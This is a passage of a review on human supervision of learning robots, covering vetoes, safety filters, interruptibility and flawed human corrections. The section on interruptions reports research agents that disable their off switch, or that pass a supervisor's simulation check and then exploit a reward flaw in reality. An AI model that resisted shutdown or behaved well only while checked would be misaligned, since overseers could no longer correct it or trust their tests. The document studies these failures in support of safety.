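
In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the classifier needed 120 examples of these attempts. The person therefore had to supervise the agent for 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

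The agent soon learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and after that it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples to teach a classifier one very simple rule would have taken about 110 days of round-the-clock work. Safer agents therefore make guards harder to train. If a team starts with good demonstrations, its agent may make few dangerous mistakes, which leaves the guard few examples to learn from.

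In Space Invaders, when the person stopped the agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of all the barriers, so the classifier got no examples for the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for these examples would take 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen.

Researchers can also use an agent that seeks out dangerous actions, so that it attempts them more often. This reduces the labour, but the person still has to catch the same number of dangerous actions. Someone who misses one dangerous action in 100 has a 70% chance of missing at least one of 120. Each miss on a real machine would be an accident, so it is safer to collect the examples in a simulator, if one is realistic enough. The person could also rest while the agent is far from danger, but this requires a way to determine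 when to call them back.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to make each label more useful. Their agent first learns to predict what its actions will do, then plans by comparing random sequences of actions and taking the first step of the best one. They think this gave the guard a better range of examples. They tested it in two small grid worlds, one of them an island, with at most 1,000 steps of human supervision.

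| Agent on the island | Dangerous actions the guard caught in a test | Times in the water without the guard | Times in the water with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trial and error | 96% | 188 | 157 |
| With planning | 100% | 100 | 22 |

The planning agent was safer, but it still ended up in the water 22 times, even though its guard had caught every dangerous action in the test. The other guard caught 96% of dangerous actions in the test but reduced accidents by only a sixth. The test examples were probably too similar to the training examples, whereas a learning agent keeps reaching new situations. A guard's test score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the number of accidents that happen while it guards a learning agent.

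### What the agent learns from a veto

A veto separates the action the agent proposed from the one the machine carried out, and the program can record either. Suppose a robot arm with a plug has reached the rim of the socket. Pushing down would bend the contacts, but the critic gives it a value of 8 because pushing has paid off elsewhere. Sliding sideways to find the opening has a value of 6. The guard blocks the push and lifts the arm instead, which leads to a future reward worth 4. After enough vetoes, the critic's estimates are as follows:

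| What the program records | Value of pushing | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The push, with the outcome of lifting | 4 | Slide |
| The push, with the outcome of lifting and a penalty of 5 | −1 | Slide |
| Only the lift, with its outcome | 8 | Push again |
| The lift with its outcome, and the push with the penalty | −1 | Slide |

If the program records the outcome under the proposed action, the agent learns that proposing a push leads to less reward than sliding, so it stops proposing pushes. If the program records only the lift, the agent's estimate for pushing never changes, and it may keep proposing pushes as long as the guard is there.

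The penalty matters when the guard's substitute is a good move. If lifting were also worth 6 and there were no penalty, the estimate for pushing would settle at 6, and the agent would have no reason to prefer sliding. It could then learn that proposing dangerous actions is acceptable, because the guard always replaces them.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared these four ways of recording a veto in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to stabilise a pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. On the drone task, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. These agents did better than the average agent without a guard. Recording the substitute helped when the guard chose the closest safe action but hurt when it chose one at random.

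Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a random substitute is often an action the policy would rarely have chosen, which is a problem for on-policy algorithms. They recommend using the penalty where possible, and recording just the substitute action only if the algorithm is off-policy. They also warn that the agent may find ways to exploit the penalty in other tasks. Both of their tasks are simple, so their recommendation is a good default but still needs testing.

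### Interruptions the agent should ignore

In the cases so far, the agent was at fault and needed to learn from the veto. But a supervisor may also stop a machine for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries the robot inside. The robot then receives no reward for the trip. Trips outside therefore average only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner wants the boxes brought in. A more capable agent might learn to disable the button that shuts it down.

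They call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, even when people have interrupted it many times. Whether it does so depends on how the algorithm values the next situation. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, use these targets:

Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the machine actually takes next

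In another example from Orseau and Armstrong, an agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying where it is, or 1 per step by taking a route through a second place. A person interrupts the agent at least half the time in that second place, and it earns nothing for each interrupted step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 in total. The route is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 with them. Sarsa includes the interruptions in its estimates, so it learns to stay. Q-learning bases its estimates on the best available action and ignores the interruptions, so it learns to take the route. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to draw the next action a′ in its update target from the agent's own policy, even if the person forced a different action.

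Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis to any case where the machine carries out a different action from the one the policy chose, including when the agent is damaged. They tested four algorithms in three small worlds. In the first, a supervisor can stop the agent unless it disables its off switch. The second contains whisky, which gives a small reward but makes the agent's later movements largely random. In the third, the agent can work in a simulation or in reality, and it can exploit a flaw in the reward in either one. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks how it would behave in the simulation and aborts the task if it would exploit the flaw there.

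| Algorithm | Off switch | Whisky | Supervisor's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Leaves it alone | Drinks it | Tries to exploit the flaw in reality and gets caught |
| Sarsa with the agent's own next action | Leaves it alone | Drinks it | Tries to exploit the flaw in reality and gets caught |
| Sarsa with the action actually taken | Disables it | Avoids it | Exploits the flaw in the simulation, where nobody intervenes |
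| Evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward | Disables it | Avoids it | Behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality |

In the third test environment, all 100 training runs of each algorithm ended this way. Agents trained with evolution strategies earned the most reward by learning to pass the check and then misbehave. Langlois and Everitt arguably prefer the agents that got caught, because the designer can then see that the reward is wrong.

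None of the four algorithms both left the off switch alone and avoided the whisky, because each either accounted for changes to its actions or ignored them. A designer can get both results by choosing which action to record for each kind of change. If the program records the action chosen before the whisky altered it, Q-learning treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment and learns to avoid it. For the off switch, the program should record what the machine actually did. Likewise, a veto should be recorded under the proposed action if it corrects a fault, but not if the machine was stopped because of rain.

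However, an agent trained to avoid vetoes may learn to evade its supervisor instead of avoiding the mistakes that lead to vetoes. This risk is small for a robot arm that can't affect the person's view or the stop button, but greater for an agent that can change settings on the computer that monitors it.

The critic in the plug experiments also uses the policy's own next action in its target, so it resembles the safe version of Sarsa. But the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to agents that store a separate value for every situation and action, not to neural networks. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether algorithms that search directly for a policy are easy to make safely interruptible, and the results for evolution strategies are not encouraging.

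The proofs also require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so interruptions must sometimes fail. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, the chance of failure after t steps is c/log t. With c = 1, about one button press in 14 would still have no effect after a million steps. That may be acceptable for bringing a robot in from the rain, but not for stopping it from hitting somebody. The theory explains how to keep interruptions from distorting what the agent learns, but preventing catastrophes requires a different guarantee.

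### Guards built on physics

Some guards don't need examples of accidents because engineers derive them from knowledge of the machine. The simplest limits how hard a robot can push. An impedance or admittance controller makes the arm respond to contact like a mass on a spring with a damper:

Mẍ + Dẋ + Kx = F

Here F is the contact force, x is the displacement, and the designer chooses the mass M, the damping D and the stiffness K. At rest, only the spring term remains. If the stiffness is 500 newtons per metre and the target is never more than 1 centimetre ahead of the arm's position, the arm pushes with at most 5 newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water. HIL-SERL uses a low-level controller of this kind underneath its policy.

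*A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* reports that controllers that limit contact force run on standard force-controlled arms and are the closest to industrial use among the approaches it compares. Their stability is easy to establish if the contact force is bounded and changes slowly. The designer has to know how much force is harmless, but doesn't need a map of the surroundings. The same limit applies to useful and harmful pushes, and 5 newtons may be enough to bend a thin contact or knock over a glass.

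A control barrier function restricts where the machine goes. The designer writes a function h that is positive in safe situations and zero at the boundary, such as the distance to an obstacle. A filter then allows a velocity v only if

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. With α = 2 per second, a robot 1 metre from an obstacle may approach it at up to 2 metres per second. At 10 centimetres the limit is 0.2 metres per second, and at the boundary it is zero. If the policy proposes something faster, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule. Suppose the robot is 10 centimetres away and the policy proposes 0.5 metres per second towards the obstacle and 0.3 sideways. The filter reduces the approach to 0.2 and leaves the sideways movement alone.

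The guarantee depends on the robot carrying out the filter's commands. At half a metre, the rule allows 1 metre per second, and a robot that takes half a second to respond will reach the obstacle before it begins to slow down. The filter also needs the obstacle's correct position, and somebody has to find a suitable h, which is difficult when obstacles move.

### What happens without the filter

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent can learn this kind of safety during training and then act without the filter. They trained agents to reach a goal in a flat simulated world without hitting obstacles or walls. Some agents trained with the filter, some with a penalty for proposed actions that broke the barrier rule, and some with both. The penalty also grew with the size of the correction the filter would make. They then tested each method on 1,000 random layouts.

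| Training | Success with the filter in use | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the agent trained with the filter but no penalty did worse than the agent trained without a filter. The filter had corrected its mistakes without a penalty, so training gave it little incentive to avoid obstacles by itself. Adding a penalty for corrections largely solved the problem.

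Removing the filter after training raised failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000, although Yang and colleagues present their method as a way to do without it in use. The agent trained with only the penalty failed 81 times, so in this test the filter made little difference to the final policy. It helped more when the researchers added random disturbances to the movement, with 91.7% success compared with 87.6% for the penalty alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training and made learning faster.

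They also trained policies for a humanoid robot in simulation and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles when following its commands would have caused a collision, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, which a policy trained without the filter and penalty could not do. The paper gives no success rates for these tests. Because all the training was in simulation, the tests also don't show that the filter can protect a physical robot while it learns.

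*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead uses the same filter during and after training. The filter's corrections are part of the environment in which the policy trains, so the policy learns strategies that rarely trigger them. This seems the better choice wherever the machine can run the filter fast enough and has good enough sensors. Yang and colleagues removed the filter because humanoid robots have limited computing power and noisy sensors.

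### Proofs and their conditions

Krasowski and colleagues reviewed guards that come with a mathematical proof of safety. Such a guard allows an action only if every situation it could lead to is safe and leaves at least one safe action to take next. It may block some safe actions, but it never allows a dangerous one. In their experiments, every guarded agent stayed safe throughout training, while agents without a guard still broke the safety rules after training. The guarded agents also learned about as fast as the others or faster, since they had fewer actions to try.

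*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter need not lower a policy's final performance compared with other safe policies, contrary to the common belief that safety during training must reduce performance. But the filter has to be good. Krasowski and colleagues point out that if it is too cautious, an automated car may learn to stay at the side of the road forever.

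The proofs of safety require a model that covers all the relevant ways the machine and its surroundings might behave, limits on the size of any disturbance, and sensors whose errors stay within known bounds. The calculations also quickly become harder as more numbers are needed to describe the system's state. One established method is impractical for systems that need more than four, and a robot arm with seven joints needs 14 for its positions and speeds alone.

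For more complex machines, researchers train the filter too. *FAITH* (2026) does this for robots with many joints, including humanoids. A safety critic learns which actions lead to failure, and a separate network replaces the policy's proposed actions with safer ones. The paper's main theoretical result assumes a perfect filter, which a trained network can only approximate. A learned filter also needs examples of failure, so the first accidents must occur in a simulator or already be in the data set.

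| Guard | What it guarantees | What somebody must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a veto | Nothing formal; depends on attention and speed | What a catastrophe looks like just before it happens |
| Classifier trained on vetoes | Nothing formal; weakest in unfamiliar situations | Enough correctly labelled examples of danger |
| Force-limited controller | A limit on how hard the machine pushes | How much force is harmless |
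| Control barrier function | The machine stays in the safe region | The boundary of that region, its own position and how it responds to commands |
| Filter with a full proof | No violation of the stated rules | A complete model with bounded disturbances and sensor errors |
| Filter trained on data | As much as its training data supports | Examples or simulations of failure |

People make all of these conditions harder to meet because no model fully predicts how they move. The survey on human-robot interaction describes barrier filters that forecast a person's movement and keep a larger distance when the forecast is uncertain. These forecasts come with a statistical guarantee, for example that the person's hand will be inside the predicted region 99% of the time, but the guarantee applies to each prediction separately. A robot that makes ten predictions a second makes 100 in ten seconds.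 If each can fail 1% of the time, the simplest lower bound on the chance that all 100 hold is 1 − 100 × 0.01, which is zero. The guarantee also assumes that people behave as they did when the engineers collected the data, but the robot's movements change what a person does next.

The survey also warns against assuming that two protections are twice as safe as one. When a person changes their behaviour, a policy trained on old demonstrations and a filter tuned on old movements can both fail at once. A limit on force doesn't depend on predicting the person, so it is worth keeping as a backstop to any other protection.

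## Handling late, inconsistent and mistaken human input

Methods that learn from takeovers rely on the person to step in promptly, judge similar situations alike and make corrections worth learning from. People often fail at all three. For *GAINS*, two operators watched 100 videos of a robot failing at various tasks, five times each, and marked when they would take over. An operator's marks for the same video differed by over a third of a second in more than half of the cases. For the less consistent operator, they differed by more than 3.3 seconds in 13% of cases.

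Human faults have different causes and leave different traces:

| Fault | Typical cause | Sign in the logs or training curves |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Slow reactions, distraction, or waiting to see if the agent recovers | Crashes just after the person takes over; the same failure returns after many corrections |
| Inconsistency within one person | No fixed standard for stepping in, or movements too fine to repeat | Very different corrections in similar situations; success that rises and then swings |
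| Inconsistency between people | Different skills and standards | Training curves and episode lengths that differ by operator |
| Clumsy control equipment | The person's hand or body doesn't line up with the robot's, or they can't feel contact | A pause or backward movement at the start of each takeover; a policy that hesitates too |
| Fatigue | Long sessions | Later and rarer takeovers towards the end of a session, although the agent is no better alone |
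| Plain error | Misjudgement or lack of skill | Corrections that move the robot away from the goal; success that falls as corrections accumulate |

These signs are not conclusive. A falling takeover rate, for example, can mean that the agent has improved or that its supervisor is tired. A team could check whether the operator's timing has changed by showing them the same recorded failures at the start and end of a session. *GAINS* names fatigue as one cause of inconsistent timing but doesn't measure it.

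### Late takeovers

Suppose a robot arm takes ten actions a second and its supervisor needs 0.7 seconds to react. The arm makes a wrong move at step 94 and the supervisor takes control at step 101, so the seven actions from step 94 to step 100 are all part of the mistake. If the program treats every step without a takeover as approved, it records all seven as good behaviour and trains the policy to repeat them. After 200 such takeovers, the data contain 1,400 mistaken actions labelled as good.

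RLIF works better because its penalty for the last action before a takeover spreads back to the start of the mistake. But the penalty also spreads back to step 90, when the arm was still doing well. The critic can learn that the action at step 90 was harmless only from other attempts in which the same action did not lead to a takeover.

A program can also label a fixed number of actions before each takeover as bad. *ReF-HIL* labels up to ten, which covers the last second at ten actions a second. If the human takes over 0.7 seconds after a mistake begins, the labels cover the whole mistake and three acceptable actions before it, but if the human takes two seconds, they miss the first half of the mistake, including the action that started it.

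A correction can also come too late to help. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) found that, in a driving simulator, the rate of collisions with the road user that had caused the danger rose from 11.1% to 28.0% when the takeover came 0.3 seconds after the moment the method chose. Taking over earlier brought no clear improvement.

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured how delay affects the trained policy. They had a program supervise a simulated humanoid so that they could control the delay. With equal amounts of data, a policy that copied the corrections earned a total reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays.

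Their remedy is to have the person grade how late each takeover was, either right afterwards or once all the data have been collected. The scale runs from 1 (the agent had made a minor mistake) to 4 (it had crashed or could no longer be saved). A cost model then compares stretches of driving using the Bradley-Terry formula from preference learning. A stretch that led to a takeover should get a higher cost than one that didn't, as long as the person was at least as tolerant of errors in the first case. From many comparisons, the model can learn which actions within a stretch led to the takeover.

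Zhu and colleagues tested this with human experts in a simple driving simulator. On a busy four-lane road, their policy crashed or left the road in 34% of tests, compared with 85% for a policy that copied the corrections. Spencer and colleagues' Expert Intervention Learning, which treats a lack of intervention as approval, failed every time. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the delays, which made its cost model too optimistic. The failure rate of their own method rose to 58% when they replaced the experts' grades with the delay they had asked the experts to aim for. The benefit was much smaller at a junction, where their method failed in 40% of tests, compared with 45% for copying. The road task took more than 2,200 takeovers.

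### Allowing for unpredictable takeovers

When a person's timing varies, the same action in the same situation sometimes leads to a penalty and sometimes to success. An ordinary critic averages these outcomes. GAINS instead trains its critics to estimate the whole range of outcomes and then chooses cautiously. Success is worth 10, and the last action before a takeover costs 1. Suppose the estimated outcomes for two actions are as follows:

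| Action | Four equally likely outcomes | Average of all | Average of the worse half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push quickly | −1, 10, 10, 10 | 7.25 | 4.5 |
| Push slowly | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 |

An ordinary critic would rate the quick push higher. GAINS samples several actions from the policy, averages only the worse outcomes of each, and takes the action with the highest average, which here is the slow push. The designer chooses what share of the outcomes to average. In the experiments, using the worst 50% or 70% worked well. Using 90% made the agent take too much risk on both tasks the researchers examined, and using only 10% slowed its learning on one of them.

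The researchers tested GAINS on four simulated tasks in which people decided when to intervene but trained programs supplied the corrections, so the timing errors were real but the corrections were unusually good. On a task of pushing three boxes into place, GAINS reached 94% success, 44 points more than RLIF and 67 more than HIL-SERL. On the two easiest tasks, a method that mainly imitates the corrections did about as well. Choosing actions without the extra caution reduced success on the box task by 13.4% and added 28 safety violations on average. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS succeeded in over 90% of recent episodes after 35 to 60 minutes.

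These results show that the method works, but not how much of the gain comes from handling inconsistent timing. The researchers never compared consistent supervisors with inconsistent ones, and a cautious critic may help for other reasons. The critic also can't detect a constant delay, because a person who is always 0.7 seconds late doesn't widen the range of outcomes.

### Deciding how far to trust a correction

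Timing is only half of the problem, because a prompt correction can still be a bad one. A designer who gives imitation a single fixed weight has to trust every correction equally. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, observed that people's reliability depends on the situation. When their operators picked up a decorative knot, they moved in much the same way each time, but where the task required precision, their movements varied widely. Their method, SiLRI, therefore learns a separate trust weight for each situation:

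loss = (−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s)d²) / (1 + λ(s))

Here d is the distance between the policy's action and the average human action in situation s, and λ(s) is the trust weight. At λ = 1, the critic and the human example count equally. At λ = 0.3, the human example has 23% of the weight.

The weight rises when d² exceeds a tolerance of 6σ + 0.1 and falls otherwise, where σ measures how much the person's actions vary in that situation. A σ of 0.05 gives a tolerance of 0.4, which keeps the policy close to the person's actions, while a σ of 0.3 gives a tolerance of 1.9, which lets the critic move the policy much further from them. In one task, the average weight rose above 1 early in training and later settled around 0.3, so the policy relied on the person at first and on the critic afterwards.

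SiLRI learned to hang the knot on a hook with 100% success after an hour, while a policy that copied corrections fell to 40% as more poor corrections came in. SiLRI's final score comes from only 15 tests, so it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. When the researchers tried a fixed trust weight of 0.5 on another task, closing a bin, the policy learned just as fast at first, but its performance dropped later.

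Consistency is an imperfect sign of quality, because a person who makes the same mistake every time also looks reliable. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a related case, in which the operator deliberately steered the robot away from danger without bringing it closer to the goal. SiLRI's success rate at moving a sandbag fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%.

OHP-RL suffers less because it treats a takeover as a preference for the person's action over the agent's. The correction doesn't have to be the best possible action, only better than the one it replaced. The loss is

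β(s) × (distance to the person's action − distance to the rejected action)

and the policy also learns from the task's reward as usual. The gate β(s) controls how strongly the preference counts. At takeovers, its target depends on the critic:

target for β = 1 / (1 + e^−(Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a_π)))

where a_h is the person's action and a_π is what the policy would do now. If the critic rates both equally, the target is 0.5. Success is worth 1 in these tasks, so the ratings should rarely differ by more than 1, which keeps the target between about 0.27 and 0.73. The critic can therefore reduce the person's influence at a takeover but not remove it. In situations without takeovers, training pushes the gate towards zero.

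OHP-RL succeeded 100% of the time on a task that required pressing a bell from above. Success fell to 76% when Mo and colleagues fixed the gate at 0.5. Without the task's reward, it was 34%, so preferences alone were not enough.

A correction can also be more reliable in some parts of an action than in others. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded how people corrected a robot arm that was plugging in a phone charger. The corrections varied about three times as much in the least consistent joint as in the most consistent one. BEE keeps a vision-language-action model unchanged and trains a small policy to adjust the actions it proposes. A separate network predicts how a person would correct each proposal and how much the correction would vary in each dimension of the action. BEE divides each squared deviation from the predicted correction by the predicted variance, so a threefold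 difference in spread becomes a ninefold difference in weight. The policy must therefore follow the person's corrections closely in the consistent joints but can depart further from them in the others.

This made little difference for the phone charger, where the original model already succeeded 90% of the time. It helped far more with hanging up a bag of snacks, which the original model never managed. BEE succeeded 85% of the time, while a version with one weight for all dimensions did much worse. BEE needs enough corrections to estimate the variances, and according to the paper, these estimates are less reliable where corrections are sparse.

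Early in training, the main critic has been trained on few successes, so it undervalues good actions that are still far from the goal. To correct this, ReF-HIL trains a second critic on human experience that ended in success, along with attempts that a person marked as beyond recovery. This critic provides a minimum value (the reference value) for the action a successful person would take (the reference action). If the reference value is 0.6 and the main critic's estimate is 0.2, training raises the estimate. If the estimate is already 0.8, training does not change it, so the policy can still learn better actions than the person's. ReF-HIL also requires the actions just before a takeover to rank below the reference action.

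ReF-HIL also limits the policy to actions similar to those people have taken. Among those actions, the critic alone guides the policy, with no penalty for departing from the person's exact action. When the researchers added such a penalty on a cable-routing task, the success rate after about 70 minutes was 45% instead of 90%, although they trained each version only once. Removing the reference values cut success on the same task from 95% to 46.7%. The limit on actions helped in four of five tasks, but the robot did slightly better without it in the fifth, fitting a gear.

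### Corrections on a humanoid

Control equipment causes the most trouble when the operator has to align many joints with the robot's. *ROVE* (2026) describes a humanoid whose operator wears a virtual-reality headset and controls its body and hands by moving their own. Before a takeover, the robot pauses while the operator copies its pose as closely as possible. Even skilled operators then hesitate, pull their hands back or need time to adapt, partly because they can't feel what the robot touches.

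ROVE therefore divides each episode into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adaptation and the recovery. It places a large penalty at the end of the adaptation, so the critic gives low values to both the robot's failure and the operator's fumbling. It then trains the critic to favour better outcomes by giving those above its estimate a weight of 0.7 and those below it a weight of 0.3. If half of the attempts from some situation end with a value of 0 and half with −100, an ordinary critic would estimate −50, but ROVE's would estimate −30. Finally, ROVE labels as good the 30% of action sequences that improve most on the critic's estimate and trains the policy to favour them.

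ROVE's optimism serves a different purpose from GAINS's caution. GAINS chooses what a robot should do next while it learns, when a bad action can cause damage. ROVE judges recordings, where averaging good recoveries with clumsy ones would hide what is possible. It updates its policy between rounds of data collection rather than during them.

Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. A policy that copied all the corrections did worse on both tasks than the policy it started from and often hesitated, as the operators had.

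The evidence for where to put the penalty is weaker than it looks, because the comparison changed two settings at once. Success at wiping the whiteboard was 80% with ROVE's usual settings and 50% when the penalty came at the start of the takeover and the system planned over a longer horizon. The longer horizon by itself reduced success to 65%, so the timing of the penalty accounts for the other 15 points, or three of the 20 tests.

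### HIL-SERL on other groups' robots

Most of these papers compare their method with HIL-SERL, which succeeded in all 100 tests of each task in its inventors' laboratory. It did much worse in most of the comparisons:

| Study | HIL-SERL's success | New method's success on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SiLRI | Closing a bin 93%, picking up a spoon 47%, pushing a T-shaped block 27%, hanging a knot 0% | 100%, 87%, 67%, 100% |
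| OHP-RL | Pressing a bell 98%, pushing a ball 36%, moving a sandbag 16% | 100%, 70%, 68% |
| ReF-HIL | Pushing a T-shaped block 17%, fitting a gear 7%, unscrewing a cap 2%, inserting a plug 0%, routing cables 0% | 100%, 95%, 100%, 92%, 95% |
| BEE | Placing a bowl (simulated) 0%, hanging up snacks 0% | 90%, 85% |

Not every group had this trouble. *UniIntervene* (2026), the forerunner of *UniIntervene++*, reports success rates of 60% to 90% on five real tasks, with an average of 81%. Liu et al. compared how long HIL-SERL and their own system took to reach 100% success on six tasks, which implies that HIL-SERL reached it.

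The tasks explain part of the gap. Yinuo Zhao and colleagues moved objects by up to 30 centimetres in each direction and let the robot's hand rotate freely. They say earlier set-ups allowed less than 10 centimetres. Tripling the range in all three directions makes the volume to explore 27 times larger. They report that a tight workspace is crucial for HIL-SERL, because its critic has to learn the value of actions from the robot's own attempts. Imitation gives a policy some direction even in a large space, which may be why copying corrections beat HIL-SERL on several of these tasks.

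Training time also matters. Luo and colleagues trained for two and a half hours on their USB task, while the longest SiLRI run lasted 65 minutes. BEE allowed 90 episodes on its real tasks, and according to the paper, tens of episodes are far too few for a policy that starts from scratch. BEE's policy started from a large model already trained on 200 to 900 demonstrations of each task. *HiL-ResRL* (2026), which also improves an existing policy, likewise found that HIL-SERL stopped improving at a lower level in the same time.

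The operator is a third factor. According to its list of contributions, two of the HIL-SERL paper's authors carried out most of the experiments, so they presumably knew when to step in. Yinuo Zhao and colleagues found that timing had a particularly strong effect on HIL-SERL and wrote rules for their operators:

1. Complete the first three to five episodes by hand.
2. If the robot then goes badly wrong, let it explore until time runs out.
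3. If it goes badly wrong twice in the same place, step in earlier next time.
4. After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

In the BEE comparison, the operator controlled the robot more than 90% of the time, although Luo and colleagues recommend short corrections. HIL-SERL therefore got almost no practice controlling the robot.

The inventors of a new method choose the tasks, the training time and the settings for its rivals, and these choices can affect the results. On the T-shaped block, SiLRI beat copying 67% to 53% in its inventors' tests but lost 55% to 87% in ReF-HIL's. It also failed completely on two of ReF-HIL's tasks and both of BEE's. The newer methods may well do worse when another group tests them. The comparisons are good evidence that HIL-SERL's original scores don't carry over to larger workspaces and shorter training, but they can't establish which method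 is best.

### Whose mistakes the studies tested

The faults in these studies were mostly real, but they came from very few people:

| Study | Human operators | Source of the faults |
|---|---|---|
| GAINS | Two in the video test; no number given for training | Real timing; programs supplied the corrections in simulation |
| SiLRI | One per task; two in a test of skill | Real |
| BEE | Apparently one | Real |
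| ROVE | Skilled operators, no number given | Real |
| OHP-RL | No number given | Real, plus deliberately unhelpful corrections |
| ReF-HIL | No number given | Real |
| Zhu and colleagues | Human experts, no number given | Real in driving; a program with set delays for the humanoid |

None of these papers reports whether its operators were also its authors. With so few operators, a method may just suit one person's habits. Teegavarapu and colleagues still have the best sample of real takeovers, with about 2,000 attempts, but their eight operators already knew how to steer robots.

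There is even less evidence about untrained users. In the SiLRI study, one skilled and one unskilled operator each trained a robot to push the T-shaped block. The skilled operator took 99 steps to complete the task and the unskilled one took 125. SiLRI averaged about 74% success across the two, while copying averaged 63% after an hour, with a lower bound of 40%. This suggests that SiLRI depends less on operator skill than copying does, but the comparison covers only two people and one task.

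Larger studies with inexperienced people have tested other things. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), 14 people with almost no experience of robot arms corrected a real robot and answered questions about it afterwards. But the researchers trained the policy on expert data, so the study can't show what a robot would learn from novices. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), 27 people with different levels of expertise supervised a simulated robot exploring a tunnel and rated the timing of their interventions as early, late or right. This could help explain why people step in when they do, but the ratings are self-reported.

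Korkmaz and Bıyık come closest to running the missing test. They recruited ten people, let them practise with the controls and trained a real robot on their takeovers. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate. The people who guided a simulated car for Wu and colleagues needed no special expertise, but driving is far more familiar to most adults than controlling a robot arm. A company that plans to have ordinary staff train robots should therefore first run a trial with several employees and compare the policies that result from each person's training.

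## Checking whether the agent still depends on the person

Even good corrections can produce an agent that works only while someone is there to correct it. This dependence may not show up in either the success rate or the takeover rate, which teams usually track during training.

### How rescues earn undeserved credit

Suppose a robot jams a plug against the rim of the socket and can't free it. A person takes over and completes the insertion, so the reward of 1 arrives 20 steps after the mistake. With a discount factor of 0.97, which HIL-SERL used for its memory card task, the jammed state gets a value of 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54. Its value for the robot acting alone should be 0, because the robot would fail from there.

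This error can change what the agent learns to do. If inserting the plug carefully takes 40 steps and always works without help, its value is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 0.30. The critic then assigns a higher value to jamming the plug, and the policy learns to enter a state it can't recover from without a person.

An ideal critic would not make this mistake. Its target uses the action that the policy would choose next, so a rescue should count only if the policy could carry it out. But the takeover stops the robot from trying its own action, so the buffer holds no evidence that this action fails. The critic has to estimate the action's value from the most similar ones in the buffer, which are often the person's successful actions. A long rescue also adds many high-value situations in which the policy has never acted. Luo and colleagues warn that repeated long rescues can make training unstable, particularly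 early on. If the policy learns the person's recovery, however, the higher value is correct.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured the inflation on five real tasks. In episodes that succeeded after a takeover, they identified the stretches where the robot had been losing progress. On these stretches, HIL-SERL's critic gave values 0.02 to 0.11 higher than the discounted reward that followed. The true inflation is probably larger, because that reward includes the success the person brought about.

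Their method, PACT, lowers the critic's targets for these stretches. A network trained on 20 demonstrations estimates how much of the task is complete, and the program marks a stretch as a mistake if the estimate drops before a takeover. It then compares two values at the moment of the takeover:

correction = max(Q(s, a_π) − Q(s, a_h), 0)

Here a_π is the policy's action and a_h is the person's. If the critic values them at 0.6 and 0.5, the program subtracts 0.1 from the target at the end of the stretch and about 0.005 at its start, where the link to the takeover is less certain. If the critic's value for the person's action is already higher, the correction is zero, even though the critic may still overvalue the mistake.

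Average success was 82.5% with PACT and 58% with HIL-SERL, and the person's share of the training steps fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. PACT also trains the policy directly towards the person's actions, so better credit assignment explains only part of the gain. On an insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method and 60% without the correction to the critic.

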